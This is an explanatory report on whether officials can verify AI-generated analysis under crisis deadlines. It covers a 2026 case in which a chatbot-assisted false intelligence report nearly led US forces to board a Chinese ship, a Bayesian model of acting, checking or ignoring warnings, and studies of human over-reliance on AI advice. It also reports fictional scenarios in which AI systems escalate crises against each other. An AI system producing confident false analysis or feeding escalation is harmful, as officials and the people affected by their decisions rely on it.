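# Whether decision-makers can verify AI-generated analysis under crisis deadlines

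## The problem, and a false AI-assisted report that nearly led to a ship boarding in 2026

AI-generated analysis is an assessment, forecast or recommendation that an AI system has written, wholly or partly, to inform an official's decision. Governments use it in intelligence work, military planning and civil administration. Verifying an analysis means establishing, from evidence other than its own assertions, whether its claims are true and its conclusion follows. A crisis may leave little time for this. The time budget is the period between receiving the analysis and the last moment the official can decide. If verification takes longer than the time budget, the official must either act on an unchecked analysis or set aside one that may be right.

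### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military. It placed components of a nuclear weapons program aboard a Chinese ship in the Middle East. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. By their account, American forces came close to boarding the ship because of the report.

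Ynetnews retold CNN's account in the most detail. An analyst at a special operations command had some intelligence about the ship's manifest (its cargo list) from the Hawaii-based US Special Operations Command Pacific. The analyst gave it to a chatbot, which combined openly available material with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other emissions) from government databases and misidentified the cargo as weapons-related.

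The report's mixing of sources matters as much as its mistake, because someone who reads only the merged answer cannot tell which part came from the manifest, which from an intercept and which from the chatbot alone. A reader of the ship report needed each claim's provenance, intelligence officers' term for the record of where a claim came from and which people and systems handled it.

The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report, and sent it out. Ynetnews pointed out that military decision-makers are used to treating documents in that format as reliable. They had some reason to, because when a person had to write every such document by hand, the format was weak but real evidence that somebody had spent time on the contents. A chatbot can produce the same format in seconds whatever the contents are, so the format is no longer much evidence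 of that effort.

The report prompted preparations to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and military aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the report. They found that an analyst had produced it with help from an AI chatbot, which had got the cargo wrong, and called off the operation.

This account has several gaps. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. It said the chatbot may have been a commercial product or a government one, though a former senior official told CNN that the government's tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". Nobody has published how long before the planned boarding the report arrived, or explained what made officials look at it again. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* observed that it is also unclear whether the analyst knew the chatbot had introduced a wrong interpretation.

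The account rests on unnamed sources. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduced CNN's opening paragraphs, in which four people described the plans to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were in the air. One source called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not answer CNN, and US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately answer the AFP news agency, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). All the later coverage relies on CNN's report, so the number of outlets carrying the story is not further evidence for it. Some outlets also changed the story. TechRadar's headline referred to "nuclear arms on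 board", where CNN had written of components.

### Unchecked and uncheckable

If CNN's sources are right, nobody caught the error between the chatbot's answer and the final preparations for the boarding. If anything, the episode suggests that a check would not have taken too long, because the officials who did look found the error while the aircraft were already flying. The false claim was also narrow. It concerned what a particular material was, and there was reporting on a manifest to compare it with.

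The right remedy depends on whether there was time to check the report. If there was time and nobody checked, the fault lies in habits and procedures. One possible cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. A rule that someone must trace the central claim back to its source before aircraft take off might have been enough. If there was too little time for a check, such a rule would not help, and the work has to happen earlier, in how the analysis is written or in what officials already know about the system that wrote it.

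It is also hard to tell how much time commanders had in the ship case. The hour set for a boarding is a planning deadline that commanders can move. The last moment for the decision comes later, when the ship reaches a port or waters where boarding is no longer possible. Nobody has published the ship's position or destination, but as an illustration, a freighter making 15 knots covers 360 nautical miles a day, so one that was 700 miles from port would have left its pursuers nearly two days. They might still have had good reasons to hurry, such as surprise, weather or the needs of the war. But when aircraft are already in the air, it is easy to mistake a deadline that a headquarters has set for itself for one it cannot change, such as a missile's flight time.

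One near miss cannot show how often either kind of failure happens. One of CNN's sources said the ship was not an isolated case but gave no other examples that an outsider could examine. Stories like this one reach reporters because something dramatic almost happened. An official who rejects a false analysis early makes no news, and neither, usually, does one who ignores a correct analysis without consequence.

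### How human analysis is ordinarily vetted

Human analysts also make mistakes, and intelligence services have built routines to catch them. In the United States, the central document is Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Director of National Intelligence reissued in January 2015 and which sets standards for analytic products across the intelligence agencies. Analysts must describe the quality and credibility of their sources, state how uncertain their judgments are and why, separate reported information from their own assumptions, and consider alternative explanations. The directive defines "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80 percent and "very likely" as 80 to 95 percent.

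Supervisors also review drafts, and specialists in other offices or agencies comment on them. The directive requires each agency to run a program that evaluates its products against the standards, but agencies may apply the standards in a way that suits a product's purpose and production timeline.

Applying these standards to the ship would have raised several questions. Which manifest entry was the basis for the claim? How did the analyst get from that entry to a weapons component, and how probable was the identification? What else could the material have been? Anyone who works on proliferation should readily think of the last question, because many industrial goods have both civil and nuclear uses. Whether anyone asked these questions is unknown. No public account describes what procedures, if any, the report went through before it reached the people preparing the operation, or establishes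 that Directive 203 governed this type of report.

Vetting time depends on the product. An item for the President's Daily Brief, the president's morning intelligence summary, can be drafted, reviewed and delivered overnight. A National Intelligence Estimate, which sets out the joint judgment of all the intelligence agencies, takes far longer. In its 2004 report on prewar intelligence about Iraq, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence described a fast track of two to three weeks and a normal track of four to eight weeks.

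The October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons, which the agencies wrote at about the fast-track pace, shows that human vetting can also fail. One of its main pieces of evidence was a set of aluminum tubes, which most of the agencies took for parts of uranium centrifuges. Experts at the Department of Energy disagreed, and the estimate recorded their dissent. The tubes were for artillery rockets. The error passed through the full process even though reviewers had weeks and a written alternative explanation. The process did leave a record of who had doubted the claim and why, which the ship report, as far as anyone has described it, lacked.

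AI can make review the largest part of the time it takes to produce a report. Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst needs six hours to draft a report and a reviewer needs two to check it. If a chatbot cuts the drafting to ten minutes, review takes up nearly all the remaining time and becomes the obvious step to shorten. The reviewer may also have several times as many drafts to check. Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI adds to the pressure on analysts to produce and distribute reports quickly, and that younger analysts who are used to the technology may trust it without enough scrutiny.

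### How much time crises allow

The time available to respond varies enormously between crises. The table compares a few real ones. For the pipeline and Cuba, it gives the time people actually took, which is the closest the historical record comes to a time budget.

| Situation | Decision | Time available or taken |
|---|---|---|
| Warning of a nuclear missile attack | Whether to respond before the missiles land | About 30 minutes' flight for an intercontinental missile, less for one from a nearby submarine; by common estimates, under 10 minutes for the president |
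| Ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | Whether to shut down the pipeline | A little over an hour |
| The same attack | Whether to pay the ransom | Less than a day |
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | How to answer the Soviet missiles in Cuba | Six days, from Kennedy's first briefing to his public announcement of a naval quarantine |
| Chinese ship, spring 2026 | Whether to board | Not public |

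None of these would have left time for even a fast-track intelligence estimate. The overnight routine of the daily brief could have been completed several times during the Cuban crisis, and Kennedy's advisers also received new photographs as reconnaissance flights continued. The pipeline company had time for little more than asking its engineers what they could see on its network. Missile warning leaves no time for a routine that starts after the alarm, so any verification has to rely on sensors, procedures and people already in place.

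AI is most attractive where decision-makers have the least time. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several uses for it in missile warning, including comparing a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles and spotting a faulty sensor before anyone mistakes its output for an attack. A machine can make these checks faster than a duty officer can. But Agahi cautions that, after detection, judging whether a launch is a real threat depends on the political and military situation. An AI system may lack that context, yet its assessment still influences people who have minutes to decide.

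### Why some researchers want the tools early

Some researchers who worry about catastrophic risk from AI want AI tools that could help in a crisis to be developed sooner. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, starts from the premise that rapid AI progress is the greatest source of existential risk today but can also supply tools for handling it. Good AI assistants could help people avoid catastrophic decisions by making sense of fast-moving events, and good forecasting systems could warn of the events themselves. To be useful when it counts, the tools that reduce a danger should arrive before the capability that creates it, since even a delay of some months may be too long. Forethought holds that markets will not necessarily produce such tools in time, because they have gaps and need time to work,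 but that deliberate effort can bring some tools forward by months and perhaps years. This effort includes collecting training data (such as records of past decision errors), building performance tests, directing computing power toward the chosen uses and preparing institutions to adopt the results. In the ship case, a special operations command had already adopted its tool, but having it early did not help because nobody had worked out when to believe it. Officials therefore need good grounds to trust the tools as well as early access to them, and Forethought itself calls for forecasting systems that are "sufficiently trusted", with strong track records. Whether officials can build that trust before a crisis is a separate question from whether the software is ready.

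### How far governments already use them

Governments are adopting AI before establishing whether decision-makers can verify its analysis in a crisis. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released the Pentagon's Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy, which includes projects to bring AI into battlefield management, intelligence and decision-making. The memo announcing it, quoted in Hindustan Times, aimed to give three million civilian and military personnel access to leading AI models "at all classification levels". According to TechRadar, the Pentagon later said that more than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil, its generative AI platform, within five months, though many were presumably using it for routine tasks such as drafting emails. On 1 May the department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their most advanced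 models on its classified networks. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) quotes the stated purposes, which include helping to "augment warfighter decision-making".

The CIA has gone further in one respect by producing an intelligence report without human writers, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (April 2026). The agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that "AI co-workers" would be part of all its analytic platforms within two years. The CIA and Britain's MI6 had both been using AI since at least 2024, but people still did the writing. China's military also wants AI for command, intelligence and targeting, among other functions. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) reviews thousands of requests for proposals that the military published in 2023 and 2024. These requests show what it hopes to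 buy, which may differ from what it has.

Better numbers are available for the civilian side of the US government. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 uses of AI that 41 agencies reported for 2025, five times the total for 2023. Part of the growth probably reflects clearer reporting rules. Where agencies gave the stage of deployment, nearly 60 percent of the uses were still pilots or had not yet started. Agencies classed 445 uses as "high-impact", which requires them to provide information about safeguards such as testing, monitoring and appeals. More than 85 percent of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of this information.

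The Trump administration also narrowed the definition behind that label. Under the Biden administration, the stricter requirements covered systems that "control or significantly influence" an outcome. Under the new definition, they cover systems whose output is "the principal basis" for one. Brookings found that agencies had downgraded 32 uses between the two years, including some tools for sorting threats at FBI field offices. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency's reason was that the tool was not the principal basis for a decision. Agencies could claim the same exemption for most AI-generated analysis, because it only informs an official who then decides, as the ship report informed the people who sent the aircraft up.

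US officials told CNN that different parts of the armed forces and intelligence agencies use different AI tools under inconsistent instructions. They said no single set of rules specifies how personnel must verify AI-generated information before using it in an operation.

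## Acting, checking or ignoring: the choice worked through with numbers

An official faces a dilemma between acting on an unchecked analysis and setting it aside only if checking would take longer than the time available, the analysis bears on the decision, and no other source is as good.

The premise about time is often false, because an official can act on an analysis without confirming every sentence. The official needs a check that would expose a false central claim, and that can be much quicker than a complete review, as it seems to have been with the Chinese ship. The premise does hold for a complete review, the kind that takes weeks for a National Intelligence Estimate.

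An analysis bears on a decision if it could change what the official chooses, and plenty of accurate analysis could not. A commander who will board a ship anyway, for other reasons, loses nothing by not reading an AI report about it. A warning can also be real evidence but too weak to change the decision, for example if it raises the probability of a threat from 1 percent to 15 percent when the commander would want 60 percent before risking a clash.

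Whether another source is as good as the AI system depends partly on the question. A consul who can telephone the ship's last port knows much less about shipping than the AI system does, but may be able to find out more about this ship. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes a workshop at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, in which technology and regional experts worked through an imagined Chinese blockade of Taiwan. When offered a hypothetical AI assistant that proposed military options, the experts wanted to weigh its advice against that of the people around the table. Another possibility raised at the workshop was that the agencies with the most money would build the most capable systems, so an AI system's influence on the discussion may depend partly on its owner's budget.

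### What a warning is worth

Sometimes all three premises hold, and the official still has to choose. A warning is the easiest kind of analysis to put into numbers, because the threat it describes either exists or does not. Suppose an AI system screens cargo ships already under some suspicion and warns when it concludes that one is carrying parts for a nuclear weapon. Every number in this example is illustrative.

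- The prior probability, p, is the chance that a ship is carrying such parts before any warning arrives. Here it is 5 percent.
- The hit rate, h, is the share of guilty ships that set off a warning, here 90 percent.
- The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of innocent ships that set off a warning anyway, here 5 percent.

The official wants to know q, the probability that the threat is real once the system has warned of it. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives:

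q = ph / (ph + (1 − p)f)

Counting ships makes the formula easier to follow. Of 10,000 ships, 500 carry parts, and the system warns about 450 of them. It also warns about 475 of the 9,500 innocent ships. So 450 of the 925 warnings are right, and q is about 0.49. The system classifies at least 90 percent of each group correctly, but slightly more than half of its warnings are false because innocent ships are so much more common. Psychologists call it base-rate neglect when people overlook this and treat such a warning as about 90 percent reliable.

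The official also has to consider what each mistake would cost. Say that boarding an innocent ship costs 100 units (L_false), letting a guilty one go costs 60 (L_miss), and a correct decision costs nothing. Boarding on the warning alone then has an expected loss, meaning the average over many such cases, of (1 − q) × 100, or about 51. Ignoring the warning has an expected loss of q × 60, or about 29. In general, acting is better than ignoring when (1 − q) × L_false is smaller than q × L_miss, which rearranges to:

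q > L_false / (L_false + L_miss)

With losses of 100 and 60, the threshold is 0.625. A probability of 0.49 is below that, so an official with no time to check should leave the ship alone.

### Adding a quick check

Now suppose the official has time to compare the warning with the manifest and make a few calls. This check rejects 70 percent of false warnings and 10 percent of true ones. If the warning is true, the delay causes a loss of 5, perhaps because the crew has time to hide the parts. The official boards only if the warning passes the check.

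The expected loss now has three parts. False warnings that pass the check add about 15.4 (0.51 × 0.30 × 100), true warnings that fail it add about 2.9 (0.49 × 0.10 × 60), and the delay adds about 2.4 (0.49 × 5). The total is about 21, compared with 29 for ignoring the warning and 51 for acting on it at once.

The check is worth the delay because its result changes the decision. A warning that passes has about a 74 percent chance of being true, which is above the 62.5 percent threshold, and one that fails has about a 12 percent chance. If both figures had been above the threshold, or both below it, the official would have made the same decision whatever the result, and checking would only have caused delay.

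Checking is the best choice until the loss from delay exceeds about 22. Beyond that, ignoring the warning is best, since acting on it unchecked still means a loss of 51. A tight deadline only removes the option of checking and doesn't make the warning more likely to be true, yet people usually cite one to justify acting.

### When the threat is common, or missing it is worse

The best choice depends on the prior probability and the losses. In each row of the table below, any value not listed in the first column is the same as in the example, and the best choice is the one with the lowest expected loss.

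| Case | Probability after a warning | Threshold for acting | Loss if acting | Loss if ignoring | Loss if checking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example (prior 5%) | 49% | 62.5% | 51 | 29 | 21 | Check |
| Rare threat (prior 1%) | 15% | 62.5% | 85 | 9 | 27 | Ignore |
| Common threat (prior 30%) | 89% | 62.5% | 11 | 53 | 13 | Act |
| Losses reversed (60 for a false boarding, 100 for a miss) | 49% | 37.5% | 31 | 49 | 17 | Check |

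When only one suspected ship in a hundred is guilty, even a warning that passes the check has just a 35 percent chance of being true, so the official should ignore it or find a much better check. When nearly a third are guilty, acting at once is slightly better than checking, because most warnings are correct and the check rejects some of the correct ones. Reversing the losses leaves checking as the best choice, but an official with no time to check should now board the ship.

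Even a fairly accurate system can do harm when the thing it is meant to detect is rare. If officials in the original example had no AI system and left all 10,000 ships alone, their total loss would be 30,000. If they used the system and boarded on every warning, the loss would rise to 50,500. Adding the check would bring it down to 22,200, so at this level of rarity the system reduces losses only if somebody checks its warnings.

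No official in a crisis knows these quantities to the nearest percent. With the losses in the example, rough estimates are enough, because checking is the best of the three choices whenever the probability after a warning is between about 38 and 86 percent. A more serious difficulty is that the losses may be much further apart than 100 and 60. If boarding an innocent ship might start a war and the official sets that loss at 1,000, the threshold for acting rises to 94 percent. The probability after a warning passes the quick check is only 74 percent, which is then far too low to act on.

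### Whether the error rates hold in a crisis

The hit rate and false-alarm rate usually come from tests in calmer times. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a key challenge for AI in nuclear decisions. In a crisis, ships change routes, armies move at night and governments close roads for reasons that may not appear in the system's data. If the false-alarm rate in the example doubled to 10 percent, the probability of a real threat after a warning would fall from 49 to 32 percent, and ignoring the warning would be better than checking it. But threats are also more common in a crisis. If the prior doubled to 10 percent as well, the probability would return to 50 percent. An official who adjusts for only one of these changes could easily reach a less accurate estimate than one who adjusts for neither.

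Chatham House also notes that American Patriot missile batteries shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 even though human operators were in the loop. Friendly aircraft over Iraq that spring vastly outnumbered Iraqi missiles, so even a low false-alarm rate could lead to many such mistakes.

American policy is making the error rates harder to know. Hegseth's AI strategy memo for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, calls for the newest AI models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. Error rates measured on last year's model may not apply to its replacement. The memo also lists testing and evaluation among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers". In remarks published by Air University, the Air Force's education center, Hegseth said that the department now treats barriers in those areas as operational risks.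 Some test requirements are probably needless, but a commander who receives a warning from an untested model has no good estimate of h or f, and therefore none of q.

### The case that officials cannot ignore it

In the example, ignoring the warning was the better choice when there was no time to check, but it still had an expected loss of 29, all from real threats. That loss grows in proportion to the loss from a missed threat. Fortune (2024) reported that Rhombus Power, a government contractor, used generative AI to predict Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months ahead with 80 percent certainty. A government that trusted such a forecast could have moved embassy staff or sent supplies early. Those steps do little harm if the forecast is wrong, so they can be justified even when confidence in it is low. With illustrative losses of 5 for a needless evacuation and 60 for a late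 one, evacuating is the better choice if the probability of invasion is above about 8 percent.

The Rhombus story is weaker evidence for acting on unchecked analysis than it looks. It describes one success by a company that sells warnings. We can't infer the false-alarm rate from one correct forecast, because that rate depends on how often the same system predicted invasions that never came. Judging whether AI forecasts are accurate in general requires scored track records. And if the forecast was as good as reported, the government client had four months, which was ample time to check it.

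A better reason officials cannot ignore AI-generated analysis is that they may not know which analysis is AI-generated. Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said that AI would help the agency's analysts "draft key judgments", edit their text and compare drafts with the standards of the profession, according to Defense One (2026). He added that it would not do the analysts' thinking for them. Even so, an official reading the finished report may have no way to tell which sentences an AI system drafted, or whether AI also helped review them. Readers who know that a report was produced without human writers, like the CIA report that Semafor described, can treat it with special care, but they have no such warning when a chatbot drafted a key judgment in a paper under an analyst's name.

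Erskine and Miller (2026) also argue in *Computer says, “war”* that AI already contributes indirectly to decisions to go to war, through the collection and analysis of intelligence. They expect states to use it directly soon because states feel they must keep an advantage over their adversaries. Removing a tool is also difficult once commands have built it into their work. According to The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026), the United States used Anthropic's AI tools in a major air attack on Iran within hours of President Trump declaring that the government would stop using them. The episode suggests that an official who decides in the middle of a crisis to set AI aside will be deciding too late. It does not prove that the military was unable to do without those tools, because no organization could replace its software within hours.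 Officials can ignore AI-generated analysis only if someone has already marked which parts of a report AI generated.

### The argument from a faster opponent

The most common argument against pausing to check is that the other side won't. In his memo, Hegseth writes that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that do not quite do what their users intend. CIA director John Ratcliffe likewise said that the agency must move fast and cannot wait for a risk-free approach (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). Both men are mainly talking about how fast their organizations should adopt AI, which takes months or years. A country could adopt AI faster than any rival and still have its commanders spend an hour checking a report before they act on it.

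Hill and Gerras (2024), two professors at the US Army War College, offer a more careful version, which is about the speed of individual decisions. They argue that more sensors, more autonomous weapons and more connections between them will speed up the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. People in that chain cannot slow the pace, and delays compound because each one means the next decision relies on older information. Overloaded officers will then find ways to cope, perhaps by approving recommendations in bundles, deferring to the AI system without looking, or changing its settings without permission. Hill and Gerras quote a user of Lavender, an AI system Israel used to select bombing targets in Gaza, who said he spent 20 seconds on each target and contributed nothing except "a stamp of approval".

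They conclude that human control in such a system would be an illusion and that autonomous weapons are probably inevitable. The model supports part of their argument. A check that catches nothing is the worst option in the example, with an expected loss of about 54, because it adds the loss from delay to the full expected loss from acting blindly. When there are only 20 seconds to check, a human signature adds very little. But their argument applies to high-intensity combat, which involves thousands of decisions. They accept that people working with AI will probably do well in some other settings. A president deciding whether to retaliate, or a commander deciding whether to board one ship, has a single decision to make and a staff to help.

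An opponent's speed can enter the model in two ways. It can increase the loss from delay, and once that loss passes 22, the official in the example should ignore the warning. It can also increase the loss from a miss, because a fast opponent exploits a miss more fully. That favors acting, but the loss from a miss would have to rise from 60 to more than about 106 before boarding without checking became better than ignoring the warning. So anyone who cites an opponent's speed as a reason to act also has to show that a miss would be worse than a false alarm, and by how much.

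The model also treats the threat as fixed, whatever the official does. This may be its least realistic feature, because acting on a false warning can create the threat. *GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Security*, illustrates this with a fictional crisis in the Taiwan Strait. An American AI system estimates an 82 percent probability of Chinese missile strikes within 96 hours. American forces raise their alert level and disperse their aircraft. A Chinese AI system classifies this as preparation for an American attack, and China mobilizes its missile brigades. The American system then raises its estimate to 95 percent because of the mobilization. The scenario was written partly with the help of chatbots and is not evidence of how likely such an escalation is.

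Chivvis and Kavanagh also warn that if an opponent has handed decisions to an AI system, an aggressive move may be a malfunction, but the other side will tend to take it as deliberate. They cite an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg in which participants were more willing to retaliate when an adversary's AI-enabled weapon accidentally killed Americans than when only a human operator was involved. Officials facing a fast opponent of this kind have more reason to find out what happened before they respond.

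### AI can slow a decision down

The Carnegie workshop found several ways AI might slow decisions down, contrary to what the argument from speed assumes. AI systems sort data but also produce more of it, and in a crisis somebody has to weigh and authenticate the additional material. The experts at the workshop immediately asked how the hypothetical assistant worked and why it made its recommendations, rather than simply accepting them. An opponent's AI would give officials even more to check. The workshop considered a fake video of Chinese security forces arresting Taiwan's president. Officials would have to establish whether it was real while the public was already demanding a response.

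A discussion among invited experts can show how delays might arise, but it cannot measure them. Officials who use AI tools every day might ask fewer questions, which would save time but not necessarily improve their decisions. Chivvis and Kavanagh accept that a slower process could lose the United States the initiative, but they think it could be worthwhile if officials used the AI system to challenge assumptions and widen the range of options. They emphasize training, because officials who already know where a tool works and where it fails can use it quickly when time is short.

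### Lengthening the deadline

This section has so far treated the time budget as fixed, but leaders can often change it. It is therefore useful to ask what would be lost by waiting another hour, and who says so. Suppose that in the ship example each hour of delay adds 5 to the loss if the threat is real. A four-hour check then adds 20 and is just worth doing, while a five-hour check adds 25 and is not. If pursuing the ship at a safe distance cuts the hourly loss to 2, the same check is worth doing even if it takes up to about eleven hours.

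A reversible step is another way to gain time. In the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy chose a naval quarantine over an immediate air strike, and he could still have ordered the strike later. In the ship example, commanders could shadow the vessel without boarding it. Suppose the loss from doing so is 10 if the ship is innocent and 15 if it is guilty, and that they learn the truth while following it. The expected loss is about 12, well below the 21 for a quick check followed by boarding. That result depends on learning the truth. If nobody uses the extra time to investigate, the official faces the original choice again with fewer options.

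In a confrontation between armed states, the other side may not see a reversible step as reversible. In a second fictional scenario from *GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink*, India responds to an AI warning about Pakistan by quietly dispersing some forces, strengthening air defenses and adding patrols, which its leaders consider modest precautions. A Pakistani AI system classifies these moves as preparation for a first strike, and Pakistan moves a missile battery. Shadowing a freighter is much less likely to cause such alarm than dispersing nuclear-capable forces. For an incoming missile, there may be no reversible step that helps.

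Officials can also check whether the ship's manifest contains the entry that the report relies on. This requires only the manifest and somebody to read it, whereas establishing what is inside the containers may require the boarding that the commander is trying to decide on. The check would not settle whether the ship is guilty, since a matching entry is not proof and smugglers falsify manifests. But if the report misstates the manifest, the commander has a good reason to hold the aircraft while somebody checks the report for other errors.

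## How people under time pressure treat AI advice

An official who has time to look up the manifest may still not do it. The calculations in the ship example assumed that the official would choose whichever of acting, checking and ignoring had the lowest expected loss, but real people often don't. They may over-rely on AI, accepting output that is wrong, or under-rely on it, rejecting output that is right. Automation bias is one cause of over-reliance. One cause of under-reliance is algorithm aversion, the tendency to favor one's own judgment over an algorithm's advice despite evidence that the algorithm does better.

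Researchers have observed that people under time pressure sometimes rely too much on AI advice and sometimes too little. Someone in a hurry might accept the AI's answer because it is already there, or ignore it because reading it takes time. Which mistake they make seems to depend a good deal on when the advice arrives and how much effort it takes to get.

### Advice that arrives with the question

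The clearest evidence that time pressure increases over-reliance comes from *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024). Paid online participants played a game in which they prescribed medicines to sick aliens by working through a list of logical rules. Everything they needed was on the screen. Most participants also saw a recommendation from an AI system, with a one-line reason. It recommended the best medicine about 60 percent of the time, an inferior but workable one 20 percent of the time, and a wrong one 20 percent of the time. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of inferior or wrong recommendations that a participant's answer matched.

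In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked on puzzles for 20 minutes each, some with a timer and a suggested limit of 60 seconds per puzzle. When the AI's recommendation appeared together with the puzzle, people's answers matched 41 percent of the poor recommendations without a timer and 59 percent with one. Swaroop and colleagues suspect that this is due to anchoring, in which people start from the first answer they see and adjust away from it, and that a deadline makes them stop adjusting too soon.

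Yet their average score fell only from 0.77 without timers to 0.74 with them, on a scale that gave half a point for an inferior medicine. The average for people without AI help fell from 0.66 to 0.51. Under time pressure, people who followed a flawed system too readily still did much better than people working alone, because most of its advice was good and some of the rest earned half a point.

The smaller experiment did not confirm the increase. Its 159 participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers, and their over-reliance was 56 percent with timers and 51 percent without, a difference that could easily be chance. Swaroop and colleagues noticed that people who had worked with a timer kept up the same fast pace after it was removed, which would have hidden an effect. They came up with this explanation after seeing the data, so it is less secure than a prediction.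 If it is right, a crisis staff might keep working at emergency speed even when it has time to slow down.

### Advice that people have to ask for

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, let people choose whether to consult the AI system. Their three experiments, with 1,372 participants in total, used seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, on each question. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions and the obvious wrong one to others, at random, with a short justification either way.

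In an experiment with 359 people and no time limit, participants with access to a chatbot consulted it on a little over half the questions. When they did, they followed its right answers 93 percent of the time and its wrong answers 80 percent of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Access to the chatbot also raised participants' confidence in their answers from 65 to 77 on a 100-point scale, although about half of the chatbot's answers were false. Participants who happened to get more false answers were not reliably less confident.

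The 80 percent figure covers only the questions on which people chose to consult the chatbot, and people who had already worked out the answer had less reason to consult it. Across all the questions the chatbot was set to answer wrongly, people consulted it and followed its answer about 42 percent of the time. Some of them would have given the same wrong answer without it, because it was the one that comes to mind first.

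People working alone got 46 percent of the questions right. People with access to the chatbot got 71 percent right when it was correct and 32 percent when it was wrong. Assuming people followed a chatbot just as readily whatever its record, it would have raised the average score as long as it was right more than about 36 percent of the time. But the average score counts all mistakes equally, so it is little comfort to an official for whom one kind of mistake does ten times as much harm as another.

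In another of the experiments, 485 people answered the questions either with a 30-second limit on each or with no limit. The limit did not make people follow wrong advice more often. They followed it 72 percent of the time with the limit and 75 percent without. People with the limit followed right advice less often, 67 percent of the time compared with 80 percent without, perhaps because some of them asked the chatbot and then ran out of time.

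Two differences may explain why the deadline increased over-reliance in the alien puzzles but not here. Asking a chatbot uses up part of the 30 seconds, whereas the recommendation in the puzzles took no effort to get. Also, people who already follow three-quarters of the wrong advice can't become much more over-reliant. For an official, a finished report is more like the recommendation in the puzzles, because its conclusion is usually at the top of the first page.

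The table shows how the time limit, and a reward combined with feedback, changed the share of questions people answered correctly. Frequent users are those who consulted the chatbot on at least two questions.

| Condition | Everyone, on a question without the chatbot | Frequent users, chatbot right | Frequent users, chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 47% | 80% | 20% |
| 30 seconds a question | 33% | 71% | 12% |
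| No reward or feedback | 42% | 77% | 27% |
| Reward and feedback | 64% | 85% | 41% |

With 30 seconds per question, frequent users scored more than twice as high as people working alone when the advice was right, and about a third as high when it was wrong. The comparison is rough because frequent users selected themselves and may differ from other people in ability. Still, it suggests that the quality of an AI system matters at least as much under a deadline as without one.

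Shaw and Nave offered people 20 cents for each correct answer and a ticket in a $20 lottery, and told them immediately whether each answer was right. Together, the reward and feedback raised the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 20 to 42 percent, but people still followed most of the wrong advice they asked for. Shaw and Nave always applied the two together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Officials in a crisis have plenty of motivation but get almost no feedback, since they may not learn for months whether an assessment was right.

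### Experts with ten seconds

Experts also gave AI advice more weight under time pressure, though the change was small. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts, more than half with over 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in images of tissue. The experts judged 20 images alone, then judged the same images again two weeks later with an estimate from a real AI model. Half the images had a ten-second countdown, and the picture blurred before it ended, but the experts could still answer late.

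The researchers calculated how much weight each expert gave to the AI model. If B is the expert's own earlier estimate, A is the AI model's estimate and F is the expert's final one, then:

weight = |F − B| / (|F − A| + |F − B|)

The weight measures how far an expert moved from an earlier estimate toward the AI model's, from 0 (kept the earlier estimate) to 1 (adopted the AI model's). It averaged 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it. If an expert first estimated 40 percent and the AI model estimated 60 percent, those weights would give final estimates of 49.8 and 51 percent. The increase in weight is probably not due to chance (p = 0.005), but it moves the answer by about one percentage point when the two estimates differ by 20.

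A higher weight does not necessarily mean over-reliance. The AI model was highly accurate on about half the images, and following it more closely on those would have helped. Part of the measured weight may also not reflect the AI model's influence, because an expert who sees the same image again two weeks later will often give a slightly different number even without advice.

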